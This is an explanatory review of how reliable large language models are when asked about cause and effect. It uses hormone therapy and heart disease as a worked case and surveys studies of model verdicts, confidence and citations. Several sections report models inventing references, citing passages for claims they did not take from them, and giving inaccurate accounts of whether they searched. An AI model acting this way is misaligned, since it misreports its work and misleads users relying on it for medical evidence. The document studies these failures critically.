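# Reliability of causal claims made by large language models: sources, study quality and over-reliance

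## What a causal claim needs, and where a language model gets one

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People often ask chatbots about cause and effect, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks or whether screen time harms sleep. The replies tend to sound confident and often cite no source the reader could check. Whether to believe them depends on both the model and the research behind the question, and some of that research is much weaker than it looks.

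A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing would change another. An association means only that two things vary together, for whatever reason. "Women who take hormones after menopause have fewer heart attacks than women who do not" describes an association, while "Taking hormones after menopause prevents heart attacks" is a causal claim. A woman deciding whether to start hormones needs to know whether the causal claim is true. For years, large studies found the association and many doctors acted on the causal claim, which a large experiment later failed to support.

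Language models learn from medical writing, which blurs the distinction between causation and association. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo point out in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* that many journals restrict causal language to studies that assign the treatment at random. Other researchers therefore write "associated with" or "linked to", but readers still infer causation. For *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, reviewers rated how strongly papers implied a causal effect, and found that only 13.8% of abstracts didn't imply one. More than half of the reviewers read the word "association" as at least partly causal.

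A claim also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Hormones protect the heart" leaves open which women, which hormones, compared with what, and by how much. A checkable claim states a population, a cause, a comparison, an outcome, a direction and a size. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial result that can be stated this way. Mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 (population) who were given a daily tablet of oestrogen plus progestin (cause) had a higher (direction) rate of heart attack and coronary death (outcome) than those given a placebo (comparison), with 39 cases per 10,000 women per year instead of 33 (size). Epidemiologists who work without experiments increasingly ask for even more detail. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (2026) describes the practice of writing down the ideal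 randomised trial, including who may enter and when follow-up starts, and then arranging the available data to resemble it.

### Why an association can mislead

Confounding, reverse causation and selection account for much of the difficulty in establishing cause. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can vary together even if neither causes the other. In reverse causation, the outcome or its early signs influence the supposed cause. Selection problems arise from who enters or stays in the groups being compared.

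The Nurses' Health Study has sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years since 1976. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) used it to follow 70,533 women past menopause for up to 20 years. The study was observational, meaning the women chose for themselves whether to take hormones. After adjusting for age, current users had 0.54 times the risk of a major coronary event that never-users had. But users were also leaner and smoked less, which is confounding. Adjusting for those and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71, roughly the range of values compatible with the data), and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. Each adjustment brought the estimate a little closer to 1, which would mean no difference. However,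 researchers can only adjust for what they measured, and these adjustments did not include income.

Grodstein and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation by excluding women who reported heart disease, stroke or cancer, since illness might have led them to change their hormone use. Selection bias was harder to deal with. The questionnaires recorded who was taking hormones at the start of each two-year period, so a woman who started a month later and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire still counted as a non-user and never joined the group of users. That group therefore consisted partly of long-term users who had come through the early months unharmed.

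The researchers had a decent argument against confounding. Nurses have similar training and access to health care, and the results barely changed among women who saw a doctor regularly or who had no cardiovascular risk factors. The researchers concluded that confounding by lifestyle "probably does not explain our observations". Their result was not unusual. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies that estimated a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin.

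### What the randomised trial found

The Women's Health Initiative, a set of American trials that began recruiting in 1993, tested the idea directly. Its investigators randomly assigned 8,506 women to the combined tablet and 8,102 to a placebo. Because the assignment was random, nothing about a woman could influence which tablet she received, including her smoking, her income and anything nobody thought to measure. Randomisation therefore removes confounding at the start, apart from chance differences that shrink as a trial grows. It also rules out reverse causation, since a heart attack in year three cannot affect an assignment made in year zero. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported that the two groups were nearly identical at baseline. Current smokers made up 10.5% of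 each, and average body mass index was 28.5 in both.

Randomisation does not eliminate selection entirely. Volunteers may differ from other women, and 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets. The investigators still counted every woman in her original group, which keeps the comparison fair but dilutes any effect.

They stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had crossed a preset safety limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. For coronary heart disease, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups over time, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), or seven extra events per 10,000 women per year. In the final analysis by Manson and colleagues it was 1.24, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.60 after adjusting for repeated checks of the data. The trial did not show the 30 to 40% protection that the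 earlier studies had suggested. The evidence that the treatment harmed the heart is weaker than the evidence against protection, and it is strongest for the first year, when the hazard ratio was 1.81.

### Explaining the gap

Confounding was the obvious explanation, because women who took hormones were already healthier and better off. One summary of a review of studies up to December 2000 states the finding in its title, *observational studies adjusting for socioeconomic status and lifestyle show no association*. On this account, earlier researchers had not adjusted for enough of these differences.

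Later work suggested that the timing of use also mattered. The Women's Health Initiative had followed 53,054 women outside the trial, a third of whom were taking the combined hormones when follow-up began. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) found that hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots in this group were 39 to 48% lower than in the trial. Most of the observational evidence came from long-term users, so it largely missed the risky period just after starting, which the trial captured. Once the researchers accounted for time since starting and for confounding, the two sets of results were rather similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

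Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, including Grodstein, reanalyzed the nurses' data in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They treated the data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who started combined hormones with women who did not. The apparent protection almost disappeared. The hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up and 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years. The intervals are wide, but unmeasured lifestyle differences alone can't easily explain a result that changes this much within the same cohort. Much of the error seems to have come from comparing existing users with non-users.

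Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap to length of follow-up and time since menopause. The role of time since menopause is still disputed. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and some researchers think hormones affect the heart differently when women start them near menopause. In the trial the hazard ratio was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause and 1.71 for those at least twenty years past it, but that difference could have arisen by chance. Rossouw, Aragaki and colleagues (2025), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms*, reanalysed data from trial participants with hot flashes or night sweats. They found no clear effect on cardiovascular disease at ages 50 to 59 and a raised risk from age 70.

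In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from hormone products. In *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025), the Women's Health Initiative takes no position on the warnings, but notes that no similarly large trial since its own has changed the balance of known risks and benefits for oral therapy. In September 2026 an observational study of more than 2,700 women with hot flashes or night sweats found a 22% lower cardiovascular risk among those who started hormones around menopause. According to Trani's *Hormone therapy use for hot flashes and night sweats*, the researchers warned that users differ from non-users in ways the study could not fully address, and that the findings do not support taking hormones to prevent heart disease.

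Observational studies are still useful, because trials can cost too much, take too long or be unethical, and many questions will never have one. The nurses' data also came close to the trial's result for stroke. Grodstein and colleagues reported a relative risk of 1.45 with combined therapy, and the trial's later figure was 1.41. Such agreement is fairly common but far from dependable. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* notes that systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question by a stated method, generally find that trials and observational studies agree. Yet in one such review, the estimated size of the effect differed by more than half in 62% of the comparisons on the same topic. An observational study supports a causal claim to the extent that its design rules out other explanations, so readers have to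 look at the design to judge the claim.

### Grading the evidence

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. It is one of five factors reviewers consider when they use the GRADE system to rate their confidence in a body of studies. The others are disagreement between studies, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, imprecise estimates, and the tendency of some results to go unpublished. *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults* defines the four grades. "High" means reviewers are confident that the estimate is close to the true effect, and "moderate" means it is probably close but could be substantially off. "Low" means the true effect may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it is likely to be. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026)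 lists the wording for each grade, from high to very low: a treatment "reduces" a risk, "probably reduces" it, "may reduce" it, or has effects that are "very uncertain". Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so one trial's results can receive different grades. The hormone trial recorded 290 breast cancers but only 47 cancers of the womb lining, and its estimate for the latter ranged from a halving of the risk to an increase of almost half. Assigning these grades takes judgement, which a language model may or may not exercise well.

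### Two routes to an answer

A model can answer a causal question from patterns it learned in training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts its training text well. This process leaves no index of which document contributed what, which is one reason the model's answers can lack sources.

Repetition in the training text does affect a model's answers. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, showed that how often words occur together influenced the factual answers of earlier models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the more often two things appeared together in the training text of the small open models OLMo and GPT-J, the more cleanly the model encoded the relation between them (a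 correlation of 0.82). Those relations were plain facts, such as a country's currency. For cause and effect, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models answered correctly more often when the right causal statement was frequent in their training text and the reversed one was rare.

Word order also affects which event a model identifies as the cause. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes models that treated whichever event a text mentioned first as the cause. There is some basis for this, since for 40 common causal relations, the cause came before the effect in about 61% of the passages that mentioned both.

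These experiments need training text that researchers can search, so several used small open models. The largest current models may well evaluate their training text more carefully. Still, how often people repeat a claim is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested it. The written record on hormones and the heart includes years of papers reporting a protective effect, two decades of warnings after the trial, and renewed promotion in recent years.

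The other route is retrieval, in which software searches for documents and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. A deep research agent runs many such searches and produces a long report with citations. Retrieval gives readers sources they can open, and it can bring in findings published after training ended. But the answer also depends on what the search returns. A search on hormones and heart disease in late 2026 might well return Trani's article, whose headline links the therapy to lower cardiovascular risk but whose cautions come several paragraphs later. The model may also fill gaps with material from training without marking which claims didn't come from the documents.

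Whichever route the model took, the reader has to check separately whether the verdict is right, whether it can be traced to a source, and whether its confidence matches the evidence. A source here means a document that is identified precisely enough to open and that contains the support for the verdict. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. A model that replies "yes, hormones prevent heart disease" and links to the nurses' study of 2000 has given a real source for a claim that the Women's Health Initiative trial did not bear out. A bare "no" may be correct but gives the reader nothing to check. A model that cites the Women's Health Initiative for the flat statement that combined hormone tablets cause heart attacks has the right trial but is too confident, because the final estimate was also compatible with no effect.

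## Asking for a verdict: how often models are right, and why they say yes too often

Much of the case for asking language models about causes rests on two early studies. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave models the names of two variables, such as "altitude" and "temperature", and asked which one influences the other. In this example, altitude affects temperature. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), Du, Chen and colleagues say this work showed that models could answer from the names alone and beat traditional statistical methods, which look for signs of causal direction in data. They add that such tests mostly cover common-sense causation.

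Predicting the result of an experiment is harder. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. In these experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to see different messages and compared their answers to measure the messages' causal effects. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how various Americans would respond to each message. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones (1 would be perfect), which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters.

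*Nature* later published a version of this study. In a commentary, Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, points out that GPT-4 estimated the effects at around twice their real size. It often predicted correctly which message would work better, but was much less reliable at predicting how large the difference would be. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

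Other forecasting studies found similar accuracy, with large differences between models and topics. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. The method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, but performed poorly on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

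These are good results for questions about how people behave. Survey experiments in particular test how people react to text, which probably suits a system trained on human writing. The results provide little evidence about whether a model can tell which treatments prevent heart attacks.

### Repeating causal facts or working them out

A common objection is that models only repeat causal statements from their training text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that text contains causal facts as word patterns, so a model can reproduce "smoking causes cancer" without inferring anything about smoking. In their experiments, the models of the time were weak even at reproducing such facts. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took the milder view that models could answer questions covered by existing knowledge,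 but could not yet discover new causes or support high-stakes decisions that need precision.

Some later evidence fits the objection. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* linked accuracy to how often the training text stated a relation. It also reports that models' confidence in a correct relation fell as contrary statements became more common. But the *Nature* version of the forecasting study found that GPT-4's predictions stayed accurate for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended, so GPT-4 can't have been reciting those results.

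Repeating the training text is fine for someone who just wants an answer, as long as research has settled the question and the text reflects that. Measuring how often this repetition misleads people requires a test that includes false claims.

### Seventeen medical hypotheses

Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 17 hypotheses from an earlier analysis of diagnosis codes for diabetic patients who repeatedly visited the emergency room. A typical hypothesis was "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". Four clinicians had assessed the hypotheses, of which 11 counted as supported and 6 as unsupported.

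The researchers gave all eight models the same prompt. They told each model to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", and to start with "Yes" or "No" on whether such evidence exists in the peer-reviewed literature. After a "yes", the model had to list the three strongest papers, each with a link and the exact title, abstract and supporting quotation. After a "no", it had to explain how it had searched. The prompt leans towards "yes" because the model's task is to find support, and the researchers did not try a neutral version.

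Two annotators independently checked all 136 answers and settled disagreements by discussion. They compared each verdict with the clinicians' view, then looked up every cited paper and link. For papers that existed, they checked the abstract, the quotation, and whether the paper supported the hypothesis or reported only an association. They made 1,067 judgements in total.

Most of the eight models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, a recall (the share of true claims accepted) of 1.0. But the models rejected only one to three of the six unsupported hypotheses, a specificity (the share of false claims rejected) of 0.17 to 0.50. Five of the models got 12 of the 17 verdicts right, one more than a program that always printed "yes" would have.

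| Model | Correct verdicts (of 17) | Papers cited | Papers that exist | Papers that support the claim | Correct links | Real supporting quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
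| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The evidence was much worse than the verdicts. Across all eight models, 103 of the 369 cited papers existed and 55 of the links were correct. Only 9 of the 103 real papers came with a genuine supporting quotation. Giving good verdicts also did not mean citing good sources. Mistral got 12 verdicts right without citing a single real paper, and Llama 4 Maverick, which had the best verdicts, cited only one paper that supported the claim it was judging.

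GPT-4o's row needs some caution. Its reported recall was 0.54, so it rejected nearly half of the true hypotheses. But it cited 46 papers, which would take at least 16 "yes" answers at three papers each. It may also have listed papers under some of its "no" answers.

It is also unclear which models searched for anything, because the researchers relied on the models' own replies about this. Mistral, Qwen and both DeepSeek models replied that they had not retrieved any documents, yet when they explained a "no", they described keyword searches, in several cases naming databases such as PubMed. Llama 4 Maverick reported retrieving documents, but 36 of its 42 papers did not exist. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models with retrieval generally gave better evidence. That may be true, but these replies are weak grounds for it.

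Ahmed and colleagues call the study preliminary, and six false hypotheses is very few. For a model that rejected one of them, a 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from below 1% to 64%. Testing eight models doesn't help much, because all eight judged the same six hypotheses. Some of the individual claims, such as that diabetes causes kidney disease, are in any medical textbook, so the models may have learned them in training even though, as the researchers stress, the list itself was not online. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The leading commercial models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but none of the studies in this section tested them.

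### What a "yes" is worth

The harm from low specificity depends on how many of the claims are true in the first place. The share of "yes" answers that are correct is:

(recall × share true) ÷ (recall × share true + (1 − specificity) × share false)

Suppose someone asks about 100 claims, of which 10 are true, and the model accepts every true one. If its specificity is 0.17, it also accepts about 75 of the 90 false claims, so only 10 of its 85 "yes" answers (12%) are correct. If its specificity is 0.50, it accepts 45 false claims, and 10 of its 55 "yes" answers (18%) are correct.

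Ahmed and colleagues found that 69 to 79% of "yes" answers were correct, but 65% of the hypotheses they tested were true. Nobody knows what share of the claims people really ask about are true, though it is presumably high for standard medical facts and low for claims in supplement adverts. If the share were 10%, a model that accepted every true claim would need a specificity of nearly 0.99 for 90% of its "yes" answers to be correct. A "no" from such a model is far more reliable than a "yes", because the model never rejects a true claim.

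The same arithmetic appears in a much larger test. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma 4. Each question asked whether one variable in a published causal diagram directly causes another. The six diagrams covered subjects from COVID to coal gasification.

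Only direct causes count here. For example, exposure to a virus leads to infection, which leads to a positive test. Exposure causes the positive test only indirectly, so a model that calls the link direct is marked wrong. The models made that mistake for 40.0% of indirect links. They also accepted 36.0% of reversed links and 28.2% of the remaining pairs with no direct link.

Overall, the models rejected about 71% of the false links, much better than in the 17-hypothesis study. But few pairs of variables in a large diagram have a direct link, so wrong "yes" answers can still outnumber correct ones. On the largest diagram, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the "yes" answers were correct on average. On the smallest diagram, with 7 variables and 8 true links, the average was 42% for the smaller models and 61% for the larger ones, though Kumar and colleagues found signs that five of the models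 had already learned that diagram.

Some of these errors matter less to an ordinary reader than to a statistician. If exposure causes infection and infection causes a positive test, then preventing exposure prevents the positive test, so exposure does cause the positive test in the everyday sense. Kumar and colleagues also had only one reference diagram per subject, and some of the links missing from it may be real, though the reversed links are harder to excuse.

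The models still gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 84.6% of the reversed links they wrongly accepted, and for 80.8% of the indirect ones. Their stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 36% of the time for the smaller models and 45% for the larger ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

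### Confounders and causal diagrams

Anyone assessing an observational study needs to know which confounders it should have adjusted for, and might ask a model. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested models on this question using the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had already had a heart attack. In its placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their tablets reliably and men who did not. A placebo shouldn't affect survival, so nearly all of that gap must come from confounding. Analysts in 1980 adjusted for confounders and reduced the gap only to 9.4 points, but later researchers chose and adjusted for them better and reduced it to 2.5.

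Experts have published several lists of confounders for this trial, and Huntington-Klein and Murray compared the models' answers with them. In late 2024 they asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the variables on those lists. They also asked about variables that experts had considered and dropped, and about 60 that no expert had chosen, including blood type, hair loss and date of entry to the study.

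When the researchers asked directly whether a variable was a confounder, the models said yes for 59 to 72% of all variables. When they instead asked separately whether the variable was related to taking the tablets and whether it was related to dying, 82 to 94% counted as confounders. Part of that increase comes from a lenient scoring rule, which counted a variable as a confounder even if the model described it as statistically related but not causal.

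Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one of the better results when asked the separate questions. It had an 80 to 86% chance of correctly labeling a variable that experts had selected, but a 65 to 74% chance of mislabeling one they had rejected. Its specificity was therefore 0.26 to 0.35, within the range from the 17 hypotheses. Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that the models may have been right and the experts wrong, but the models contradicted themselves too often for that to be a good explanation. The trial should also have been an easy case, because GPT-4o and Claude both had some information about the published discussion of its confounders.

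When asked open-ended questions, models made a different kind of mistake, leaving out known risk factors. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked GPT-4o and o1 to draw a causal diagram for a study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They used several styles of prompt, ran each three times, and checked the resulting 15 diagrams for seven risk factors from a standard cardiovascular risk score. No diagram included all seven factors, seven diagrams included six, and all 15 omitted race.

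Cholesterol was missing from six of the lists, including all three by o1. It is an obvious confounder in a study of statins, because doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. Aziz and Brookhart also found that some of the references were invented. They tested only one clinical question, and a risk score is a rough standard for judging the lists, since it includes predictors of disease that may not be confounders. Still, GPT-4o accepted most of the variables that Huntington-Klein and Murray asked it about, but left out important ones here, when it had to write the list itself.

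### When the model has the data

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge cause and effect from data they are given instead of from memory, using a task that psychologists use on people. Models received lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each patient took a medicine and whether they recovered. In all 1,000 lists, the medicine made no difference. For example, if 40% of the patients who took it recovered, 40% of those who didn't take it also recovered. The model then rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

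The correct rating was 0, but the median was about 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, while Claude did in 4.6% of its ratings and Gemini in 20.5%. Some of the lists used made-up names such as "Glimber medicine", and the models rated those treatments no lower than real ones. Recall of specific facts cannot explain that, though a general expectation that medicines work might. Carro and colleagues warn that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would push the ratings up. They also had no human comparison group and did not try prompting the models to reason step by step, which might have helped with a task that is basically counting.

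Du and colleagues tested ten models on harder problems, using 75 artificial datasets built around well-known traps. One trap was Simpson's paradox, in which, for example, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. This can happen when age is a confounder. Each problem came in five versions. In the easiest, the researchers named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it. In the hardest, they only asked whether the treatment affects the outcome, as most people would.

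The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 61% of the available points on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest. The marking may explain part of that drop, since the easier versions also stated what a good answer should contain. When the models could write code to analyse the data, o4-mini's score on the hardest versions rose to 33%. Code helped most of the stronger models, but several weaker ones wrote faulty programs and did worse. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on a sample of 150, its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

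Du and colleagues also tried changing the name of a drink while keeping the data the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial under either name in all four cases, including the two where the data showed harm. Four cases prove little, but they suggest that a model given the data may still answer on the basis of what sounds likely.

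### How to ask

The wording of a question can change a model's answer. Four precautions are to word the question neutrally, ask about the opposite claim separately, allow "no good evidence" as an answer, and ask more than once. Researchers have tested some of these better than others.

Direct evidence for neutral wording comes from a slightly different task. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a news headline for each of 100 abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest. When the researchers worded the request as if the abstract had shown cause and effect, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose by 17%. Asking "Why do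 hormones protect the heart?" also assumes cause and effect. A more neutral version is "Does taking oestrogen plus progestin after menopause raise, lower or not change the rate of heart attacks, compared with a placebo?"

Asking about the opposite claim in a separate conversation is an easy way to detect a model that answers yes to everything. If it answers yes both when asked whether hormones prevent heart attacks and when asked whether they cause them, neither answer is good evidence. None of these studies tested this as a remedy. The nearest evidence is from Kumar and colleagues, who asked about each direction of a link separately and found that models often answered yes to the wrong one.

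They also had four of the models choose between the two directions and "no direct edge" in a single question, with mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the true links, up from 8%, but it added so many false ones that its diagrams got worse overall. On the largest diagram, it drew a link for 91% of the unlinked pairs, compared with 13% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Asking one question with every option is therefore not a dependable substitute for asking separate questions.

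Allowing the answer "no good evidence" makes sense, but its effect is largely unknown. Huntington-Klein and Murray offered "not sure" as an option when they asked models directly about confounders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it about 14% of the time, GPT-4o about 10%, and o1-preview never, and all three still accepted far too many variables as confounders. The researchers did not run the same questions without "not sure", so the option may have helped a little. "Not sure" also differs from "no good evidence", which is a claim about the research that a reader can check.

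Researchers have tested repeated runs the most. Huntington-Klein and Murray asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each question ten times. With the direct question, each model gave the same answer all ten times for about two-thirds of the variables. With the separate questions, GPT-4o did so for 40%. When the researchers moved "not sure" from last to first in the list of options, GPT-4o went from always calling a variable a confounder to never doing so, or the reverse, for 16% of variables.

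Rewording the question each time is better than repeating it exactly, since a model may respond consistently to one particular phrasing. Kumar and colleagues used five styles of prompt and counted how many gave the same answer. In the larger models, right answers had higher agreement than wrong ones about 77% of the time, but higher stated confidence 45% of the time. With only six diagrams, though, the advantage was not statistically significant. Keeping only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported raised the share of correct links from 25% to 33%. Two-thirds of the remaining links were still wrong, so even a consistent "yes" needs a supporting source.

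## Finding the sources: missing, invented and dead references

When a model answers from its training, it has no record of which sources the answer came from, because every training document adjusted the same internal numbers, known as weights. If a user asks for a reference, the model writes one as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. The authors, journal and year will look plausible, but they may not belong to any real paper.

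A model's output often has no single document to credit, because many pieces of training text usually influence it (*Citation*, 2023). *Citation* suggests labelling training documents so that a model could learn to name them, and *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to do so. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists untraceable sources among the traits that set models apart from traditional sources of health information.

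Adding search doesn't fully solve this. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed a fact in every passage they gave to a model, so a model that still gave the original version must have answered from training. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, did this 73 times and attached a citation to 71 of those claims, about the same rate as for claims they took from the passages. Each of those citations pointed to a passage that gave a different answer. The setup is artificial and the models are small, but the result shows that a model can cite a passage for a claim it didn't take from that passage.

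### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Some researchers have tried to link answers to their sources by searching the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. The tool finds runs of words in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, fetches up to ten documents containing each, and ranks them by how closely they match the topic. For the largest OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds on average. Outsiders can't do the same for the main commercial chatbots because the companies keep their training data private.

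This can help users check facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found documents with the same words, often with the address of the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the claim from other documents with different wording. A match can also be misleading out of context, since the words "hormones prevent heart disease" could come from an article explaining that this is a myth.

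The tool can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool often failed to trace longer pieces of copied code after someone renamed the variables. Paraphrasing would presumably hide the origin of prose in the same way.

Another approach is to estimate which training passages most affected an answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model with 8 billion weights. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages found by the paper's method had more effect on the model's answer. Many of those only strengthened a general pattern. For a question about which country a college is in, for example, they might be passages about other colleges. The two kinds of passage overlapped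 more as models grew and trained on more text, so the difference may be smaller in today's models. Even a perfect account of what influenced an answer might not give the reader a document that supports it.

### Invented references and wrong details

A reader looking for the source of an answer can run into four problems. The model may give no reference, which is common in ordinary chat and leaves the reader to search from scratch. It may invent a reference to a work that doesn't exist. It may name a real work but get the co-authors, year or identifier wrong, though a title search will usually still find the work. Or it may link to a real page that has since gone offline, though an archive may still have a copy.

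In the 17-hypothesis study, most of the cited papers did not exist. The best models now invent fewer references, but the rate depends heavily on the topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write literature reviews on three mental disorders, then searched for all 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 6% of the references on depression, a heavily studied disorder, 28% of those on binge eating disorder, and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. Only 10 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder had every detail right, compared with 41 of 64 on depression.

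Narrower questions raised the rate of invented references in some cases but not all. In a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 11 of 24 references, compared with 6 of 36 in a general review of the disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower review had the lower rate. Linardon and colleagues generated only one review for each combination of disorder and scope, so chance may explain some of these differences. The overall pattern is still a problem for readers, who most need a model's help finding sources on topics where sources are scarce.

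Newer models invent fewer references than early ones. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 published papers, without letting it search. When the model used little reasoning, they matched 78.3% of the references to real works and found no acceptable match for 12.4%. When it used more, the figures were 84.8% and 6.8%. Some of the unmatched works may exist outside the databases they searched.

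Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it, again without search. The share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, replying that it could not supply reliable details. Declining is more useful to a reader than inventing a reference, but it lowers the overall share, and 21.3% of the references Claude Opus 4.8 did give were invented.

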